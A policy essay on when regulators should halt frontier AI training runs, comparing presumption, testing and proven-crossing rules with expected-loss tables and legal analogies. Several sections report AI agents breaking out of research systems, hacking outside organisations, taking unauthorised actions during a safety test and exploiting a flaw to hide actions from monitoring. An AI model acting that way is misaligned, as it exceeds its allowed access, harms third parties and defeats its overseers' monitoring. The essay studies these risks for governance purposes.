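One objection is that deployment is not the only danger. A rival government could steal a company's methods even if the company never released the model, and a company that waits until it is close to danger may not be able to stop in time. This objection is weaker against the testing rule, which stops training as soon as any model crosses the trigger. But stopping a run does not protect what the developer already knows about building such models from theft.

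Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement and companies would press them to approve, so dangerous work could receive official approval. Officials might also favour some companies over others. The lack of a way to make a convincing safety case is a serious problem for B if its model already has the dangerous capability and its developer wants to continue under safeguards. It matters less for C if its model clearly lacks that capability, because it is much easier to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous than to show that a strong one is under control. Auditors would face the same pressure in both cases.

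A scheme that punishes bad results also gives companies a reason not to look for them, and Westover worries that they would avoid tests in which their models might misbehave. Under the testing rule, C's developer has to allow the test, but the process starts with a test of A's model. If A's developer can choose how thoroughly to test that model, there may never be a crossing to report.

Writers at AI Futures would rather restrict how companies use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on making their models more capable, compared with 64% in its example of a company today. Auditors would check the figures. An earlier AI Futures proposal would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, most of it published, leaving at most 5% for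 everything else. Westover also suggests barring companies from using their newest models for AI research. Auditors can check limits like these without judging whether a model is dangerous. The limits also apply equally to every company, which gives officials less room to punish one they dislike.

One objection to uniform limits is that they also stop safe work. Under a 15% cap, a developer training a model to tutor schoolchildren loses as much as one training a model to attack networks, and neither gains anything by proving that its run is harmless. AI Futures concedes much of this. *How to pace the US frontier* ranks a well-run system of risk assessment above compute limits, because it would reward companies for using safer methods and let them advance when the evidence was good. The paper also says that a constant limit gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when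 the time is worth least. Westover's disagreement with safety cases is therefore largely about whether anyone could run them well today.

The reply is weaker against limits that reserve a share of compute for safety research, as AI Futures proposes. But harmless commercial work would still slow down, and auditors would have to stop companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety work. To deter this, AI Futures would make companies publish the results, so any company that cheated would be helping its competitors at its own expense.

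A cap could make the testing rule easier to run. If companies trained more slowly, evaluators would have fewer checkpoints to test each month and more time to improve the tests. Christiano (2026) makes a related argument in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters most. But a cap would not settle how the authority should treat B and C on the day after A's crossing, because both companies could stay within 15% of their compute and still finish their runs later.

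## Halting only runs shown to be dangerous

Under the proven-crossing rule, B, C and D all keep training after A's model crosses the trigger. The authority can halt B, for example, only by showing that B's model has crossed it too. How strict the rule is depends on which test is used, whose result is accepted, how many repetitions are required, and which other versions of the model the finding covers.

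### What counts as a demonstrated crossing

Karnofsky (2024) writes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that most tests of dangerous capabilities use tasks much easier than the ones that would cause a catastrophe. As with the biology questions discussed earlier, success at these tasks doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky suggests pairing each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. For biological weapons, the test might be whether the model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making one. Such a test would be slow and expensive, but it is the kind that should count as evidence under this rule.

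The authority can still use an easier test to decide when to start the harder one. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's 2025 statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had "passed our early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. An alert falls short of a crossing, so it would not stop the run, but it would be a good reason to pay for a limit eval.

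Sometimes a model demonstrates the capability during testing. Astra found and exploited two zero-day vulnerabilities during a benchmark, which a model without the skill is very unlikely to do by luck. Evaluators should still check that no human helped and that the answers weren't in the training data, and repeat the test on new targets.

Indirect tests produce more false alarms. With the error rates used earlier, a dangerous model fails 80% of the time and a safe one 10%, so each failed test multiplies the odds of danger by eight. The number of failures needed to show that a run is dangerous depends on how likely danger seemed before testing.

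| Run | Probability of danger before testing | Failed tests needed to exceed 50% | Failed tests needed to exceed 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| C | 5% | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0.1% | 4 | 5 |

B needs the fewest failures because A's result already makes it suspect. A's crossing therefore matters even under this rule, though it can't stop B by itself. The table assumes that the tests err independently. If B's model did well because the answers had leaked into its training data, rerunning the same test would give the same wrong result, so a second evaluator should write new tasks.

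A developer's own finding that its model has crossed the threshold can count immediately, because under this rule it stops only that developer's run. A finding that the model has not crossed needs outside confirmation, which companies have been reluctant to guarantee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores for letting third parties replicate their evaluations, at 50% and 25%, and both kept control of the decision. All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference. The authority would therefore need a legal power to obtain checkpoints and publish what it finds.

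Applying the proven-crossing rule also requires knowing whose model is involved. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists an attempt by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The evaluator Transluce said the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Under the rule, even a successful attack would not halt any training run until someone traced it to a particular model.

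### Copies, later versions and the aviation standard

An exact copy of a model has the same weights, so a finding about one covers the other. Later checkpoints from the same run and fine-tuned versions will usually keep the capability, unless the developer trained specifically to remove it. It makes sense for the finding to cover these too, unless the developer shows that the capability is gone. This is a small exception to the requirement of proof, but without it a developer could escape a finding by training for one more day.

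Earlier checkpoints should each get their own test, because the capability may not have appeared yet and the developer may need one of them to restart the run safely. A model that another company trained on the outputs of A's model should also get its own test, since it may have learned only some of that model's skills.

American aviation law uses a somewhat wider standard. Under 14 CFR 39.5, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on use. If the FAA finds that a part in one aircraft tends to crack, it can order airlines to inspect every aircraft of that type without first finding a crack in each.

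This is a useful intermediate rule for training runs. It requires proof that one model is dangerous, but also covers untested models that share its design and are likely to share its danger. Copies and later checkpoints of A's model are clearly covered. B's model probably isn't, because a different company designed it, just as a fault in a Boeing wing wouldn't justify grounding an Airbus.

But airworthiness directives also cover engines and other equipment, which several manufacturers may install in their aircraft. AI developers can share components too. Two companies might start from the same openly released model or buy the same hacking exercises from a supplier. If A's model got its capability from exercises that B's developer also used, the aviation standard would give the authority a reason to stop B. It would give a reason to stop C or D only if their developers had used the exercises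 as well.

The standard would be harder to apply to AI. The FAA knows which aircraft share a type design because it approves the design in advance, but an AI authority would not know which runs share a component unless developers had to disclose what went into them. A 30% chance of danger might also fall short of "likely", although evidence of a shared component would raise that chance.

### What the companies have promised

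The proven-crossing rule is fairly close to current practice, because AI companies' promises to pause depend on their own models. One of Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria was whether a company had a clear policy of stopping development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less.

Even the best commitments had gaps. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at Critical capability but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, but its wording about models in use was weaker. xAI said that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". These scores are based on what the companies had written by December 2025, which may differ from what they would do. Some companies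 had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

Some of these policies could make a pause less likely once a rival had crossed the threshold. Meta's promise applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. If A's model already enabled a particular cyberattack, a company in B's position could argue that its own model was no longer unique. Under Anthropic's policy, the company might lower the safeguards it required of itself if a rival had developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI had a similar clause.

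Alaga and Schuett would make B stop after A's crossing, whereas these clauses could let B continue with weaker protection. The clauses make some sense, because a second dangerous model adds less risk if anyone can already use the first. But if every company compares itself with the least careful one, standards can fall across the industry. A proven-crossing law should therefore define the trigger by what a model can do, regardless of what rival models can do.

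### The training pauses of 2026

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and shut down a service it used for training. The company also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then restarted the work piece by piece.

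OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning described earlier. It attributed the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical capability. OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs to more secure systems.

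OpenAI also introduced a rule that its own staff should treat certain alarms as real unless they can show otherwise. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI can be this strict because the pause affects one activity and may last only a few hours. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

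At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the decision to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said that the model had kept treating its environment as a simulation even after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

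OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* puts the length of the pause at 11 days.

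Outsiders had not confirmed that OpenAI's systems were secure. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which had examined them earlier in the year, reported several further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

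Anthropic's postponement of its next training run by at least six weeks, to January, does not fit the pattern of halting only runs shown to be dangerous. Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The run had not begun, so there was no model to test for whether it had crossed a danger threshold. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so he evidently sees the postponement as a way to slow down.

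In the other cases, each company stopped its own work because of what its own models had done, as the proven-crossing rule would require, but the evidence did not prove a crossing. OpenAI acted partly on preliminary results about Astra, and the break-ins were accidents during testing rather than measurements against a trigger set in advance. A law that allowed a halt only after proof would not have required OpenAI to stop the work it chose to stop in August.

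The companies also decided for themselves when to stop. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", which leaves OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. Models from Google and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems during testing, but KTVU mentions no training pause at either company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

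### The case for requiring proof

One argument for the proven-crossing rule is that a company should answer for its own model. C's developer may have chosen a different training method because it thought the method was safer than A's. If A's result stops C, the developer gains nothing from that choice and has less reason to make it again. This argument is weaker for B, which used a method similar to A's.

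Another argument is that officials should not be able to stop a company just because nobody has proved its work safe. In the Benzene decision of 1980, the US Supreme Court struck down an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that cut the workplace limit for benzene from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, but OSHA had not established how dangerous it was at ten parts per million. It had assumed that no level was safe and left industry to prove otherwise. Justice Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

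OSHA had used something close to the presumption rule, so the decision is a warning to anyone who wants to apply that rule to AI in the United States. But it does not require proof that B has crossed. Stevens did not ask for scientific certainty, and he allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions. He suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant. A well-supported 30% chance that B's model could break into hardened systems would probably count as a significant risk too, but it would be difficult to support that figure.

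The proven-crossing rule also leaves less room for abuse. Officials don't have to decide which runs are comparable, so they can't define the group to include a company they dislike. A leading developer that falsely declares its own model dangerous stops only itself. Applying the same limits to every company would also avoid singling anyone out. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki of OpenAI proposed such limits in November 2026 but did not say where the first should be set. Common limits would also stop harmless runs, which the proven-crossing rule would not.

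Requiring proof should also make halts more accurate, in that most halted runs really would be dangerous, but this measure leaves out the dangerous runs that are allowed to continue. Among 1,000 runs like C, 50 are dangerous. If nobody tests them, the proven-crossing rule lets all 1,000 continue and makes 50 mistakes, while halting them all makes 950. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a wrongful halt, the 50 missed dangers do as much harm as 2,500 wrongful halts. The proven-crossing rule then does more than twice as much harm as halting every run, even though it makes far fewer mistakes.

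### When proof comes too late

The most serious objection is that proof of danger may not come until the harm occurs. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking abilities, but Google did not disclose this until September, after a newspaper asked about it. Until then, anyone who needed proof about Gemini would have had to rely on Google for it.

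Proof can also take years to gather. After the Benzene decision, OSHA carried out a full risk assessment and in 1987 adopted the same limit of one part per million. Workers remained exposed under the old limit in the meantime. OSHA estimated that a working lifetime at that limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's example of a significant risk. Justice Marshall had warned in his dissent that the Court's approach would leave regulators powerless when the science was uncertain.

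Early evidence is not enough if the authority responds too weakly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive covering the whole type, but it required only changes to the flight manual. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the type three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people. The aviation standard allowed the FAA to impose requirements on undamaged aircraft after one accident but did not specify how strict those requirements should be.

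The proven-crossing rule also gives an advantage to developers who don't test. A has to stop while B continues, even though B may have the same capability. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. B's developer could overtake A's just by not testing for the capability that stopped A.

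Halting only runs shown to be dangerous would give developers a good reason not to test. At the earlier error rates, B's model has a 31% chance of failing a test, so its developer risks a halt only by testing. The testing rule reverses this incentive, because B stays halted until somebody tests it.

A duty to test on a schedule, whether or not another company's model has crossed the threshold, is the best reply to both problems. Some companies already set their own schedules. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic based the frequency of its evaluations on both elapsed time and compute, and that Naver, a South Korean company, specified evaluations every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. But seven of the 12 companies they assessed scored 10% or less on this point.

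Compute is a better basis for scheduling tests than the calendar alone, because a model can change a great deal in three months of a large run. An outside evaluator should run the tests. The authority should also halt any run whose developer misses a test without a good reason. The developer would have broken an obligation, so the authority would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

If testing is required, this rule differs from the testing rule only in letting a run continue until the result arrives. By the earlier figures, pausing 1,000 runs like C is as bad as 100 wrongful halts. A test would catch 40 of the 50 dangerous models, and pausing would prevent any harm those 40 might do before the result arrived. This justifies the delay only if at least 5% of the harm from a dangerous run would occur in that period. For runs like B, the threshold is about 0.8%, because more of them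 are dangerous. With good security and a test that takes days, letting C train in the meantime seems reasonable, but doing the same for B is much harder to defend.

### Applying the rule to B, C and D

Suppose the authority treats a crossing as proven when it is more likely than not. It tests each run on schedule, halts the run if it reaches the number of failures given in the earlier table, and otherwise lets it continue. The losses below again count a wrongful halt as 1 and a missed danger as 50.

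| Run | Failures needed | Cost with no testing | Cost with scheduled tests | Best of the earlier options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 15.00 | 3.07 | Halt (0.70) |
| C | 2 | 2.50 | 0.91 | Pause and test (0.70) |
| D | 4 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Continue (0.05) |

The figures for scheduled tests are optimistic. They leave out the cost of testing and any harm done before a halt, and they are based on the assumptions that the tests err independently and that any dangerous capability is already present when the tests are run.

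Scheduled tests prevent most of the harm from letting B continue, but one dangerous model in five still passes, and B is too likely to be dangerous for that to be acceptable. An authority that had to prove that B had crossed the threshold would need a much more accurate test to do as well as one that halted B without proof. The aviation standard could help if investigators found that B shared the component that made A's model dangerous.

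For C, the proven-crossing rule performs almost as well as the best earlier option, and most of the remaining difference comes from requiring a second failure. After one failed test, C has a 30% chance of being dangerous. This isn't proof, but it is well above the roughly 2% at which halting is better than continuing. Halting C after a single failure would reduce the loss from 0.91 to about 0.60. If the law requires proof, the authority should at least be able to pause C briefly after the first failure while a second evaluator repeats the test.

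The duty to test matters most for D, because the presumption and the testing rule never apply to a run of its size. Requiring four failures protects D's developer from false alarms and still gives the authority a 41% chance of catching a dangerous model. Halting D after a single failure would produce a loss of about 0.11, more than leaving it alone, because nearly every run halted that way would be harmless. But there may be many more runs of D's size than of B's, and testing all of them four times could take evaluators away from B. The schedule would be more practical if small runs first received a screening test that takes little effort, and only those that raised an alert received a limit eval.

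## Who bears the cost when the rule is wrong

A strict rule puts most of the expected loss on developers and their customers, while a lenient one puts it on anyone a dangerous model might harm. The table below adds up the losses from runs B, C and D, using the earlier illustrative values, in which a wrongful halt counts as 1. Neither B's nor C's developer rebuts the presumption, and nobody tests the runs under the proven-crossing rule. As before, D continues under all three rules.

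| Rule | Loss from halts and delays | Loss from missed dangers if M = 50 | Total if M = 50 | Total if M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | 1.65 | 0.05 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| Testing | 0.37 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 0.44 |
| Proven crossing | 0 | 17.55 | 17.55 | 0.35 |

If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a wrongful halt (M = 50), the presumption rule does the least harm and the proven-crossing rule does about ten times as much. If the two errors are equally bad (M = 1), the order reverses. The proven-crossing rule does the least harm when M is below about 1.3, the testing rule when M is between about 1.3 and 18, and the presumption rule when M is above about 18.

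Losses from halts and losses from missed dangers fall on different people. At M = 50, halts account for about 97% of the expected loss under the presumption rule. Missed dangers account for about 91% of the expected loss under the testing rule and all of it under the proven-crossing rule.

Good administration reduces the differences between the rules. If C's developer proves that its method is different and the authority then tests C instead of keeping it halted, the presumption rule's total falls from 1.70 to about 1.45. Testing the runs on a schedule cuts the proven-crossing rule's total from 17.55 to about 4.0, very close to the testing rule's. Most of the difference between those two rules therefore comes from whether anyone tests the runs, and very little from who has to prove what.

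Adding up losses gives a dollar lost by a shareholder the same weight as a dollar lost by a hospital that attackers have locked out of its records. Some people will reject this because the hospital had no say in the run, while B's investors knew that regulators might interrupt the business and could have put their money elsewhere.

### Developers and their investors

A pause might cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, according to Alaga and Schuett. In its share-offering filing of October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a delay in training its next model and warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

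AI companies rely heavily on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. During a six-month halt, many customers would keep paying for the older models if rivals had nothing better, so the company would lose less than 80% of its revenue. If a rival had a better model, those customers could leave quickly.

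A developer must also keep paying for computing capacity during a halt. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. One group of contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If all of that capacity stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $4.3 billion. In practice it could use most of the chips to serve customers or do safety research. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers should decide in advance which projects they would work on during a halt, and avoid promising release dates.

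NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth could strain Anthropic's finances and make a default more likely, because customers pay for what they use while many infrastructure costs are fixed. But the company can survive a short halt, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures quoted by newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A smaller developer with large fixed costs and little cash might not survive the same halt.

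The change in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of what the delay cost. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on 30 November, when Amodei publicly announced the delay. According to the blog Tech Trenches, they rose about 7% that morning, but index funds had to buy the shares that day. Investors had also known since the October filing about a delay of more than a month.

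A developer's loss also differs from H, which counts everyone's losses. If B's customers switch to a rival during the halt, the rival gains much of what B's developer loses. Society loses only the difference between B's model and the next best one. An authority that asks B's developer what a halt would cost should therefore expect an overestimate.

Holland & Knight lists fiduciary duties and private lawsuits among the risks for companies that agree to slow down. Shareholders could ask why the board gave up revenue voluntarily. They would have a weaker complaint if the law required the slowdown, so directors may find it easier to defend in that case.

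### How much time a halt takes away

The size of the loss depends partly on whether a developer can catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. The developer might quickly reach the point where it would have been without the pause, or it might resume at its old pace and stay behind by the pause's full length. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere in between.

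Lifland reports figures from the AI Futures Project, which has tried to estimate the effects of several delays. The figures are outputs of a forecasting model, not measurements, and each is the median of a wide range.

| Delay | Modelled effect |
|---|---|
| Starting one main training stage six weeks late, while research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| A 14-day waiting period | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
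| A 60–90-day waiting period | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later, and nearly all white-collar work about 3.5–5 months later |

During a waiting period, a company may not use its new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The estimate for the longer period assumes it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week postponement.

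Two or three days is only 5–7% of six weeks, so in this model a company that keeps doing research makes up nearly all the lost time. Users wait only slightly longer, but society also gains little time to prepare. Halting B could still protect people in another way, because its developer could improve security before there is a finished model to steal.

A company could also lose more time than the halt itself lasts. Rodriguez describes a future in which one company's AI does all of its research. If a competitor paused for a month, it might fall several months behind, and the gap would keep growing. She admits that nobody knows whether this would happen.

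The authority can choose whether B's developer or the public bears more of the burden by deciding whether research may continue during the pause. If research continues, the developer loses less, but Alaga and Schuett warn that improvements made during the pause could combine into a sudden jump in capability when large-scale training resumes. If the authority stops research too, the public avoids some of that danger, but the developer loses more.

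### Users, followers and bystanders

Most users lose little from a short halt because they keep the models they have. The Semafor column *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, provided companies built more data centres. The losses fall mainly on people who need something that current models cannot do, such as the new cures and abundant robotic labour that Fist and Khan mention in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The loss is far greater for patients who die waiting for a cure than for customers waiting for a better chatbot.

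Companies trying to catch up are in a worse position. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its IPO, can afford government testing, resident evaluators and a long waiting period much more easily than a smaller company trying to reach the frontier. Aditya Sinha, a public policy writer, argues in The New Indian Express that requiring a certificate once a model reaches a certain capability keeps companies in the order they were in when the rule began.

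A's crossing could even help its developer, which would have time to win customers from B's and C's developers if it may sell the model with safeguards while B and C are stopped. Making A stop too, as Alaga and Schuett propose, would reduce that advantage. D's developer would still benefit, because its run is small enough to be allowed to continue. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. The presumption rule could disadvantage C's developer in this way if that developer chose a different method for safety reasons and could not prove it quickly.

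Sinha adds that every measure meant to slow China would also slow countries further behind, such as India. Followers may also depend on the leaders' progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American advances. These companies can, for example, train on the outputs of American models or buy the same training materials later at a lower price.

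If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap might hardly change. A halt would then harm the leading country less than its companies fear, but some of the harm would fall on countries that had no say in it. The argument is weaker when the authority stops training but leaves existing models on sale, because followers can keep learning from those. ChinaTalk expects direct limits on American development to shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

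The people exposed to a missed danger may have no connection with AI companies. Sinha points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked outsiders, so OpenAI's customers had no reason to consider that harm when choosing a product. Companies that lose from a halt can hire lawyers and lobbyists, whereas most people B's model would harm do not know that B exists.

### What officials get blamed for

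The officials who decide whether to halt a training run bear almost none of the harm from wrongly halting it or wrongly letting it continue, but they do get blamed for mistakes. If a drug regulator approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and their families can testify, but if it delays a drug that would have saved people, most of them never find out. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug.

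In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman examined a 1962 American law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. After it passed, the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing out on good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas later found that drug research had become less productive in both the United States and Britain, though more so in the United States. The law was therefore probably responsible for only part of the fall.

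Later studies also suggest that delay can do serious harm. From 1992, American drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Strobeck estimated in 2005 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. In 2019 Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones for particular diseases. For pancreatic cancer, they calculated that regulators should accept roughly a 25% chance of approving a drug that does not work, instead of the usual 2.5%.

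Wrongful delay can become visible if the people who suffer from it organise. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA reviewed drugs faster for diseases with more press coverage or richer patient organisations. Regulators can also earn public credit for caution. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up thalidomide in the early 1960s and received a presidential award after the drug caused severe birth defects in other countries.

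This bias only partly carries over to training runs. People who would have benefited from B's model are even harder to identify than patients waiting for a drug, because nobody knows what the model would have done. Voters also seem to worry more about speed than delay. Wiblin cites a poll in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Both facts would encourage an authority to halt too many runs.

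On the other hand, B's developer is a visible victim and may have billions of dollars at stake. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI blocked a proposed self-regulatory body in August 2026 with three phone calls to the president. Alaga and Schuett worry that a government friendly to the industry may expect its regulator not to enforce pauses. Officials may also escape blame for a missed danger if nobody notices that thieves have copied the weights, or if the public blames the company instead.

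The direction of the bias therefore probably depends on recent events. Before a disaster, officials are likely to let too many runs continue, because developers complain loudly and potential victims do not. After a disaster, they may halt runs like D that should continue. The FAA's response to the 737 MAX roughly followed this pattern, though the grounding after the second crash was justified.

Giving the decision to a judge could restrain an overcautious authority, but it could also leave the public exposed to harm. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill, which Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. When B was half trained, harm from it might be very likely but not yet imminent, so the court could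 not order a halt.

Measuring both kinds of mistake would help. The authority could keep the checkpoints of halted runs and later finish training a random sample in a secure facility to see how many models would have crossed the trigger. It could also test a sample of the runs it had allowed to continue. Publishing both error rates would show how often it halted runs wrongly and how often it missed dangerous ones, without waiting for a disaster. Finishing large runs would be expensive, so the sample of halted runs would have to be small.

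### Compensation for wrongful halts

The government could pay developers for wrongful halts, but American law probably does not require it to pay for short ones. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sought compensation because a planning agency had banned building on their land for 32 months while it prepared a plan. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, and that courts must consider the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

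A one-month halt of B would be hard to challenge on that basis. The developer would keep its weights and could use its chips for other work, and once a halting law existed, nobody starting a large run could claim surprise. The Court also said in 1992 that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that new regulations may make it worthless. A long halt would be riskier for the government, because the *Tahoe-Sierra* majority said that a ban lasting more than a year may deserve special scepticism.

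Congress could still choose to compensate B's developer. That would seem fair if the developer had done nothing wrong and stopped for everyone else's benefit. It might also make developers less determined to fight each halt. But compensation only moves the loss to taxpayers, and it would normally leave out B's customers, whose losses are also part of H.

An AI developer that expected full compensation for a halted run would have less reason to avoid runs that looked dangerous. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro showed a similar effect in 1984: full compensation encourages landowners to build too much on land the government may later need. The authority would also halt too few runs if it had to pay for wrongful halts out of its own budget but paid nothing for missed dangers.

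It is also hard to know which halts were wrongful. If the authority paid whenever a halted model passed a test, about 9% of the payments for runs like B would go to developers of dangerous models, and developers would have another reason to hide what their models could do. Paying only for documented costs, such as chips the developer could not use for anything else, would limit both problems, and developers that withheld records should get nothing.

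### Paying for the tests

Tests are cheap compared with idle chips. Anthropic's SpaceXAI contracts will cost $3.1 billion a month, or about $100 million a day. If halts left that capacity idle, a testing team with a $100 million annual budget would pay for itself by shortening the halts by a total of one day a year. Developers should therefore be willing to fund enough testers to prevent a queue, as drug companies did from 1992.

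Testers may try to please whoever pays them. Alaga and Schuett describe a system in which the law requires developers to buy regulatory services from approved private auditors. Under that system, C's developer could look for the most lenient auditor. Sinha notes that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas the evaluators now entering AI companies have contracts with the companies they evaluate.

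An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 on a trial that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, and the authority could choose who tests each model and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

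A levy based on compute would be fairer to small developers than a flat fee, because D's developer would pay a tenth as much as B's. The government might still have to pay for some tests of D, since a developer should not face a large bill because officials are curious about a run with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

### Bonds

The economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed in 1990 that companies post a bond before starting an environmentally risky project. The bond would cover the largest damage that experts thought plausible. The company would get the money back, with interest, as it showed that the damage would not happen. Because uncertainty would cost the company money, the company would have a reason to do research that reduced it.

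B's developer could post a bond and keep training, and lose the money if its model caused harm. But at M = 50, a bond that covered the expected harm from one dangerous run would be 50 times H. If a wrongful halt cost society more than about $2.6 billion, the bond would exceed all of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June. It would still be far too small to cover a real catastrophe, because M is an average that includes many dangerous runs that do little harm.

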